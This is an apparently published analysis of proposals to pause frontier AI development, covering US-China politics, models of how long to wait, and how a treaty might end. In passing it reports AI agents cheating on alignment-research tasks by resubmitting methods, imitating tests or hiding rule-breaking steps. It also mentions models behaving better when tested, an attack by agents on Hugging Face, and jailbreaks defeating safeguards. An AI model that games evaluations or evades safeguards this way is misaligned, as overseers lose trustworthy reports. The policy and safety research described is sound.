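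Other senior Republicans took similar positions. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but also to stay ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, includes these remarks and quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides want to contain China. Their view suggests that an American proposal for a joint pause would also meet suspicion in Beijing.

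Trump's tone softened in November, when he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). An American pause would not meet that condition if China kept going, though a verified joint pause might. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that he had turned down calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, despite the progress he had made with Xi at their summit.

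David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, prefers the White House accord to waiting for an international agreement. In May he thought talks with China were worth exploring but would have limited results, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat frontier American systems on several benchmarks in July, Sacks warned that the United States risked losing the race and argued for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

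Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that under the accord, the six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies can start on these measures much sooner than governments could negotiate a treaty, but the accord avoids the problem of falling behind China only because it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

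### Safety research needs strong models

Researchers improve alignment by testing a system, fixing the faults they find and testing again. Belrose argued that a pause would break this cycle, because researchers would have to work on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Some of the best alignment techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, also make the models more useful. A ban on improving capability might therefore stop alignment research too.

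As evidence, she cited the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, and in her view achieved very little. She noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had conceded that its research had failed.

Belrose was also optimistic about what researchers could do with stronger models. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance, and tends to produce the simplest solution that works. She therefore expected training to remove any secret plan to harm people, since such a plan would not improve performance. But a plan that never affected the model's behaviour during training would not worsen performance either. Scher and colleagues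 also stress in their draft treaty that being able to read the numbers is different from understanding them.

Her argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers have far more capable models to study, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that these models have serious faults that developers haven't fixed. A pause that began today would leave plenty of useful experiments to do. The argument would regain its force if the pause lasted until researchers had learned all they could from existing models, or if the worst faults appeared only in stronger ones. It is also a reason to pause later, as Plan A proposes, and not necessarily a reason never to pause.

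### What delay costs

If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would mean millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence is not safe either. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If the average number of years left rose only to 60, the highest acceptable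 risk would be 33 per cent.

Governments could also wait while researchers made the launch safer. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the present death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the answer is negative, it is best to launch at once. With his death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400 a year, the formula gives these waits:

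| Risk of extinction today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

When research reduces the risk very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and when it works very fast, a few years are enough. Long waits make sense only if the danger is great, and even then much of it may remain at launch. If research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is as soon as the chance of extinction falls to 19 per cent.

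Bostrom then drops the assumption that research proceeds at a constant rate. Once developers have AI capable enough to launch, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, because researchers can study the real system and use its help. About a year of fairly fast progress follows, and then the pace declines. A pause of months or a few years at that point is worth far more than the same pause earlier, and in many of his scenarios it is best to speed up until then. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, the stages are his assumptions, and he says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

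His basic model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, but the model uses a rate of 2.5 per cent because it gives everyone the same constant risk of dying instead of concentrating deaths in old age. With the lower rate, and research that reduces the risk of extinction by 10 per cent a year, waiting is better under his formula until that risk falls to about 6 per cent, rather than 19.

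Leaving out future generations matters even more. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, and Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but replied that while concern for one's children favours a longer delay, concern for one's parents favours a shorter one.

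People also disagree about whether they would personally benefit from an early launch. The old and the sick have the most to gain, but only if the risk is low enough for them to survive it. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### How a campaign could backfire

*Press Play To Continue* argues that even people who want a pause might do harm by campaigning for one. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote it in spring 2026, just after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction.

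Leicht thinks the present situation is unusually favourable. AI needs huge data centres that governments can track, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause ended the boom, the industry might regroup later under worse conditions.

He expects the campaign to fail in Congress. Its supporters come from the left of one party and the right of the other, and such alliances rarely win over the moderates whose votes a bill needs. Condemning a pause also lets moderates show that they favour growth, and some called the data-centre bill "idiocy" within hours. Reasonable safety laws may then lose support because people associate them with the campaign.

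A successful campaign for a pause could do more harm than a failed one. Safety campaigners would be a small part of a coalition that cared more about jobs, electricity bills or the power of technology companies, so they would have little say over the details. Politicians who wanted a victory before the presidential primaries would pass the American half of the plan and put off the treaty. Computing power, money and skilled people would then move abroad, even if only one country refused to join the pause.

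Campaigners often reply that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht answers that this works only if moderates share the radicals' goal, and he could find none who wanted a milder pause. He would rather start with transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections, then develop independent audits, and then pass narrow laws to fix the problems the auditors find.

Events since then have weakened part of his argument. More than a thousand AI employees have asked for the means to slow down, and Amodei has proposed a milder alternative to a pause that several rivals endorsed. Independent audits have also advanced while calls for a moratorium grew louder. The attack on Hugging Face probably did more than the campaigns to bring about these developments, but the campaigns did not prevent them. By September, Leicht himself was discussing how a slowdown might happen, in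 Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, which warns that most institutions can't keep up with AI.

His warning about a law that covers only the United States is harder to answer. Team Human, a public movement, at least demands an international agreement from the start (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). But its supporters can't stop Congress from passing a domestic law first, which is easier to achieve.

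Another participant in the 2023 debate feared that public pressure would lead the companies to turn to safety work that looked good, and that they might replace their safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. The best alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so the public would struggle to tell it from work that only looked good.

### Pausing only when there is evidence of danger

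The same participant wanted regulators to require a pause triggered by a failed test as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. For example, a company might have to stop once its model could complete 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80 per cent reliability.

A conditional pause would let researchers work with stronger models before it took effect. It would probably last longer, because people are more willing to stop when they can see the danger. It is also easier to introduce, since nobody has to give up anything immediately and few people object to the principle that companies should not build very dangerous systems. An unconditional pause is simpler to explain, harder to evade, and less likely to start too late.

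A conditional pause is only as good as its tests. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would pass four times out of five. Repeated tests would still be useful if developers acted on the results, launching sooner after a series of passes and waiting longer after failures. Real tests may be less reliable than this if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

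Governments would also have to start negotiating long before a model failed, because treaties take years. After the attack on Hugging Face, supporters of a conditional pause have to say whether its condition has already been met.

### Which pauses the objections apply to

Only the objection that delay does harm applies to every pause that works, and that harm is small if the pause is short. Whether the other objections apply depends on who pauses, when and for how long.

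| Objection | Strongest against | Weakest against |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developers get ahead | A pause by one company or country | A verified pause by all leading developers |
| Researchers lack strong models | An early or very long pause | A short pause near expert-level AI |
| People lose cures and prosperity | An indefinite pause | A pause of a few months |
| The politics backfire | A popular campaign for a national moratorium | A company's own decision to pause |
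| Enforcement leads to tyranny | An indefinite global ban | A company's own decision to pause |

No pause design avoids all of these risks. A company that pauses alone doesn't create a powerful enforcement agency, but it can fall behind. A global agreement solves that problem only if somebody has the power to enforce it. The longer the agreement lasts, the greater the risk that it never ends or that an overhang builds up.

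Bostrom thinks a limited agreement might reduce some of these risks. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, both countries could suspend large training runs for a short, fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. The pause would still need a plan for using the time it gained, and critics say nobody has one.

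## What the time would be used for

A pause reduces the danger only if people use the time well. If chips piled up during a pause while researchers learned nothing more about alignment, the world might be worse off than if nobody had paused. Even someone who accepts every warning about AI might therefore ask which experiments researchers would run, who would run them, and what they would have to learn before the pause ended.

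### Why Amodei thinks there is now an answer

Amodei recalls that people responded to the pause proposals of 2023 by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" The open letter proposed that laboratories use it to write shared safety protocols. But the models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking, so experiments on them would have taught researchers little about how to prevent such behavior. Amodei compares such experiments to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Belrose made a similar complaint about the years before GPT-3.

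He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what happens when developers don't. For example, researchers can now study why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

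This shows that researchers would have plenty to study, but not that they would finish. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help, and calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

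Amodei's measures would probably not gain a year anyway. Lifland's team modelled the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to its next model would gain only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. These are middle values from very wide ranges, but they are still far below the 12 to 18 months that full waits would total over six generations.

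Lifland would use the first months of a pause for diplomacy. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Leicht, who opposes a pause but is more sympathetic to pacing, thinks pacing has the same vagueness. He writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what it means in practice, so supporters can claim benefits it would not deliver and opponents can attack things nobody wants. He still expects governments to try it soon, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

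### How detailed the plans are

A usable plan would specify the work to be done, who would do it, how much compute they would have and when they should finish. Most proposals specify only some of these.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has proposed one of the longest fixed-term pauses. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, asks for 20 years without superintelligence. Governments would first pass laws and set up regulators to prevent anyone from building AI that people could not control. They would then create a stable system of international oversight. With both in place, researchers would concentrate on a science of intelligence that could make powerful AI safe by design.

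The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule for dividing up a company's compute, which the economist Li Gan describes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the project's example, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. At most 5 per cent would be left for making models more capable, compared with half in Gan's scenario of full-speed development.

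| Proposal | Tasks | People | Compute | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Safety protocols and regulation | Laboratories and outside experts | None assigned | Six months |
| Scher and colleagues | Safety research and enforcement | Researchers and inspectors | Caps on training | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | Institutions, then a science of safe AI | Governments, then researchers | Limits on training | 20 years |
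| Plan A | Make expert-level AI honest, then find designs that people can understand | Mostly AI systems | Monitored data centres that keep growing | 2040, or later if needed |
| Amodei | Alignment, studying what happens inside models, and testing | Over 100 staff moving at Anthropic | Chips freed by slower capability research | A year or two |
| Minimum compute shares | Published safety research | Each frontier company | At least 25 per cent for safety | None |

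Plan A has the clearest order of work, but its dates come from a story, and nobody can schedule a discovery. The rule on compute shares is the only proposal that gives a figure for safety research. To enforce it, regulators would have to see how a company classified its computing. Companies might label ordinary product work as safety research, since the same training can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

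If nobody assigns the time, companies will find their own uses for it. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) describes the overhangs that the advance of frontier models has created, and he thinks time to reduce them would be strategically useful to the laboratories, even if they are sincere about safety. Anthropic's commitment of 100 staff to safety work is real, but an outsider would still need to know what those staff are supposed to produce.

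### Stopping before there is a plan

Some campaigners reply that people can stop first and plan afterwards, just as people in a burning house put out the fire before working out how it started or whether to use the stove again. These campaigners would leave most decisions until after the halt because they want everyone to have a say, and because people who agree about stopping may want very different things from AI.

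Some supporters of a pause would put social reform ahead of technical research. Societies would use the time to improve how they reason and make decisions together, so that competition no longer sets the pace of AI. Societies would also create new rights, such as the right to talk to a person when dealing with a large company, appeal an important decision to a human, avoid manipulative technology and be paid for the use of one's data.

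Governments would have to keep enforcing a pause for as long as it lasted, so comparing it to putting out a fire is persuasive about urgency but misleading about design. They would also have to decide at the start what to prohibit, which depends on what the pause is for. A ban on all training wouldn't hinder legislators writing new rights, but it would stop many alignment experiments, because researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a safety method works. Governments that began a pause without deciding its purpose might therefore ban work they later wanted.

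Even so, critics can't reasonably demand a complete plan. Research funders never know the results in advance, and companies that keep racing have no proven plan for aligning a superintelligence either. They would face the same unsolved problems with less time. Carlsmith asks critics of restraint to suppose that, without more time for alignment research, AI would kill or disempower everyone. In that situation, an imperfect plan is better than none. But the argument assumes that more time would help, and the evidence for that varies with the kind of research.

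### Faults that a test can measure

AI agents are already good at fixing faults that researchers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten such faults to work on, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

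For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, invented training methods and tried each one by training a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests for that fault and disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general tasks. The agents never saw the test questions. The rules also forbade them to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method itself.

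The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved the models' scores on a test the agents did not know about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 human researchers, who had spent an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

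The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it owed something to luck. The cost difference is harder to dispute. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Not counting the chips used for training, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher earns in an eight-hour day.

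In an early trial on a much stronger model, Chen's group had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent used only about 2,400 examples, and the trained model's alignment scores came close to those of the version Anthropic released. Those scores covered only the same ten faults, so they do not show that the model was equally well aligned in general.

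If agents can greatly reduce a measurable fault in two days, a year-long pause is hardly necessary for that kind of work. Researchers would need the year to work out what to measure. They have to identify each fault before they can test for it, and then build several good tests, because when agents optimised a model for one test alone, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and found cheating in 2.4 per cent of them, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules. Monitors could catch this because they had precise rules and access to the code, but these would not help much if an agent gave a misleading argument about how a future system would behave.

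### Research that no test can score

Plan A relies on AI systems for much harder research than this, including work whose quality nobody can reduce to a score. That research requires deciding which ideas deserve months of effort and whether a safety method that works today is likely to work on a far stronger model.

Models are not yet good at such decisions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. In each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgements they reported being strongly confident in. Experienced researchers would agree with these judgements an estimated 77 per cent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time.

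Random guessing would get about 46 of the 92 pairs right, give or take five. The model got about 55, only slightly above that range.

Baig and colleagues made the benchmark because automating safety research will require models to evaluate ideas as well as carry them out. But the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will reduce the danger. Even experts who felt strongly would disagree with one another on almost a quarter of the pairs. A model with good judgement might therefore lose points, although nothing in the results suggests that this is why the models did badly.

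*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger study of ordinary AI research, found a similar weakness. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six language models with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models were given only the literature up to 2025. They usually identified the tasks and general methods a field was working on, but rarely the specific approaches researchers then pursued. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that these were mostly poor ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

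During a pause, experienced researchers might be scarcer than time or chips. AI agents could produce thousands of proposals and results a day, and relatively few researchers would have to decide which to trust. More reviewers would help, and companies could train them before any pause began. Without enough reviewers, a plan that relied on AI labour could produce many results that people had little reason to trust.

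### Whether good training carries over

A safety method is of little use if it works only in situations that resemble the training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported an encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models then almost stopped misbehaving on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

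Kutasov's group also tried the more obvious approach of training models on cases like those in the test. This improved the models' scores on that test but not their behaviour in separate audits. A developer that looked only at the test might have chosen the worse method.

In these experiments, some training carried over and some didn't. Finding out why would be a good use of a pause, because researchers could do much of the work on existing models. But the most important case is the step from today's models to much stronger ones, which researchers can't test until the stronger models exist, so a complete freeze on capability would leave it unresolved. Raising capability gradually, as in Plan A, would let researchers test their predictions at each level, but at greater risk.

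### How a year of research might change the risk

Suppose that safety research does reduce the danger at a steady rate. Gan shows how to turn that assumption into a probability in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The hazard is the chance each month that people lose control of AI or that it fails catastrophically, given that this has not already happened. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is:

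P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is 1 per cent a month for a year, H is 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is then about 11 per cent, slightly less than 12, because the catastrophe can happen only once.

Gan takes a starting figure from an AI Futures Project example in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if development continues at full speed. The example covers the 18 months between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that surpasses the top human experts at almost everything. A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of 1.39.

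In the model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. A developer that uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research gains 0.086 units of knowledge a month, or about 1.03 in a year. A year's research therefore multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. This reduces H from 1.39 to about 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 39 per cent.

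For someone who puts the original risk at 25 per cent, H starts at 0.29. The same year of research reduces H to 0.10 and the chance of catastrophe to about 10 per cent. The pause removes 15 percentage points of risk in this case, compared with 36 in the first, although research is equally productive in both.

These results are not evidence that a year's pause would work so well. Gan chose the rate of learning so that a year's pause would bring the risk down to 40 per cent. That target is the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy, under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The answer is close to 40 per cent because Gan started from that figure. The formula is more useful for showing how much depends on the rate of learning:

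| How fast research reduces the hazard | Risk after a year, from 75% | Risk after a year, from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 75% | 25% |
| Half of Gan's rate | 56% | 16% |
| Gan's rate | 39% | 10% |
| Twice Gan's rate | 16% | 4% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. As Gan points out, no one has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

The simple calculation also leaves out the danger that existing models, which stay in use during the pause, could still cause a catastrophe. Gan includes this in a fuller formula, which brings the result from 39 back to exactly 40 per cent. The difference is small because the pause comes at the start of the 18 months, when the models are weakest.

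A later pause looks much worse on the same figures. If developers paused for a year when AI was halfway to the top-expert level, the overall risk would be about 67 per cent. They would already have faced a quarter of the original hazard, and the models in use during the pause would be far more dangerous. For the late pause to do as well as the early one, research during it would have to be about four times as productive. Bostrom and Plan A both expect research to go much faster with stronger systems, and they may be right, but a fourfold improvement is a lot to assume. Plan A would reach the higher level more slowly and with more safety knowledge, which would also lower its risk.

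### Safety first, then catching up

Gan also uses the model to design a schedule. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a government promises to keep the hazard near or below 1 per cent a month and not to delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

Without any safety research, the strongest model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If a developer used all its compute for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and reaching the limit would take about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could meet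 the limits on both hazard and delay, and the government would have to accept more danger or more delay.

Gan proposes that the developer spend all its compute on safety first and then do the development it would otherwise have done. It can do this because its compute doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year, the capability research that once needed half of its chips would need only an eighth, which leaves more for safety.

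In one version, the developer puts every chip it can spare into safety throughout. If research were only just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers would lose all the value of the developer's AI services for two years, which is 13 per cent of the value over five years. If research were as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest version would need only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers would lose about 4 per cent of the five-year value.

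The schedule is unusually specific about compute but doesn't cover staffing. A company that moved every chip to safety research overnight would soon have too few experienced staff to decide what to run on them. Gan allows for some waste, since twenty times as much compute makes research less than three times as fast in the model, but the real gain could be smaller if nobody could check the results. Companies are also unlikely to stop serving their customers voluntarily, so the schedule would have to be required by law.

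The difference between losing 13 per cent and losing 4 per cent comes largely from how sure the government can be that safety research works. Better measurements would therefore reduce the loss from a pause, and researchers could begin on them now. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are a start, because they measure how much of a fault each method removes for a given amount of computing. Researchers would still have to find out how much removing those faults lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

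## How a pause would end

To know when a pause could safely end, governments would need some measure of how far the danger had fallen. They would have to agree on this test before the pause began, because it would affect who was willing to sign. A government may refuse an agreement with no way to end it for fear of a permanent ban, or refuse one that expires automatically for fear of a brief lull followed by a faster race. Companies would also plan around how long they expected the pause to last. A company would keep its chips and engineers ready if it expected to resume training within a year, but would put them to other uses if it expected a halt of 20 years.

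*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the problem in most detail. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the computation used in any training run, while a few other countries with some ability to build frontier AI stay outside the agreement. No signatory can switch off another's data centres, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. They relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps, so meeting an exit condition may raise the cap by one step or end the agreement.

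### How earlier treaties ended

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer. None of the treaties contains a test for deciding whether it has achieved its purpose and can lapse. Their final articles mainly cover how long the treaties last and how a dissatisfied government can leave.

The START treaty of 1991, which Finke considers perhaps the closest parallel, ran for 15 years and allowed five-year extensions. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of about 14 years and ended after Japan gave two years' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no time limit, but the United States left in 2002 under a clause, found in many arms control treaties, that allows withdrawal in response to "extraordinary events". North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many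 governments still don't recognise its withdrawal.

Most supporters of a pause want AI development to resume one day, so they need an agreement that includes a test for when the pause should end. Treaties banning biological weapons never had such a test. Their drafters had little need for one, because they did not expect anyone to find a safe way to build those weapons later.

### Four criteria and seven options

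Finke judges exit conditions by four criteria. Developers can meet an accurate condition only when the risk has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. A condition is verifiable if every party can tell, from evidence it trusts, whether developers have met it. Sovereignty is how free a government remains to change its mind, which matters because a government that feels trapped may cheat. The last criterion, precedent, is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

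These criteria often conflict. For example, anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether the danger has changed. Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that less worried governments would give more weight to the other three criteria. The US government is much less worried in 2026, so a treaty it signed now would probably favour conditions that were easy to check or easy to escape.

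| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
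| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

If an agreement had no exit condition, the general law of treaties would still let the parties end it by unanimous consent, and would sometimes let one party leave after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks such a change might include an outside country gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. He grades this approach's accuracy as medium because unanimous consent would probably mean that the risk had fallen. But a single holdout could keep the agreement in force long after the danger had passed.

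The simplest option is to pause for a fixed term and then hold a conference to vote on an extension. But companies confident of the end date could spend the final years preparing to expand, and everyone with an interest in the result would lobby the same conference.

Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which an outside country has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so a signatory that had to give a year's notice might still be waiting when the outsider began training. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If the signatories could reliably predict or prevent the outsider's expansion, they could accept a longer period.

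Progress in preparedness is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. A council of experts could judge this progress, and governments might ask it whether unrestricted development would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. But governments could reject the council's answer if they were more or less cautious than the experts, or cared more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

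They could instead give the council a list of specific problems for researchers to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Finke's examples include a proof that a useful kind of AI system cannot produce harmful output, a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers, and a model that resists determined attempts to misuse it.

A 2025 test of Anthropic's safeguards shows how the last of these could mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers, and although they often succeeded on some of the ten test cases, none succeeded on all of them. In an open challenge afterward, several people defeated the safeguards on every case within five days. Governments that had raised the cap after the first result would have been relying on safeguards that a larger group could defeat.

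A period without serious incidents would be even weaker evidence, because it would show only that existing models were safe under the restrictions. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also deliberately cause an incident. The high grade for verifiability seems generous, since Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker was responsible for an incident.

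Governments could also agree to relax the cap once they had set up a single global AI project. Such a project would remove the pressure to race, but it might become much more powerful than any one country. If relaxing the cap required a particular country to join, that country could prolong the pause by staying out.

### Five years and then a vote

Finke recommends starting the pause without an exit condition, because nobody can yet write an accurate one. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up exit conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the agreement would move to its next phase. Otherwise, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, any party could leave with four months' notice.

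The idea comes from the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In 1985 governments committed to research, and two years later they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke reverses the order, setting limits at the start and exit conditions later.

Suppose such an agreement took effect in January 2028 with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. By January 2033 the organisation has proposed its conditions. The United States accepts them, but China considers them too strict and also refuses an extension. The agreement then ends, whether or not the danger has fallen. Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions jointly so that they are neither too lax nor too strict. But because the agreement ends if the parties can't agree, the less worried government has the stronger negotiating position. Finke suggests that approval by some signatories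 might be enough, which would help if a small country objected but would hardly help if China or the United States did.

Better training methods would also have weakened the cap on compute before governments voted on whether to relax it. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after five years a training run at the cap would achieve as much as one with 243 times the compute would have at the start of the pause.

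### What happens if nobody can agree

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stay in force if governments disagreed. They list some possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
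- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- Governments have set up a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. But the articles on revision and duration do not make this list a binding test. Under them, the treaty lasts indefinitely, a review conference meets every three years, and the Executive Council can amend the treaty only by consensus. If the United States decided that alignment was solved and China disagreed, the restrictions would remain. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the head of the treaty's technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency, but the changes would last only 30 days without the council's approval.

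The treaty would also be hard to leave. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it, by force if necessary. The notice period is three times as long as Finke's because Finke wants signatories to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a country that is catching up, while Scher's group wants them to stay in the treaty and stop that country.

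PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* argues that clearly stating a pause's exit condition, a guarantee of safety, would reduce the risk of the pause becoming permanent. Another version of PauseAI's proposal, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the use of even a safe superhuman system, or object to the values its developers had given it. Under that version, solving alignment would not be enough to end the pause on using such systems.

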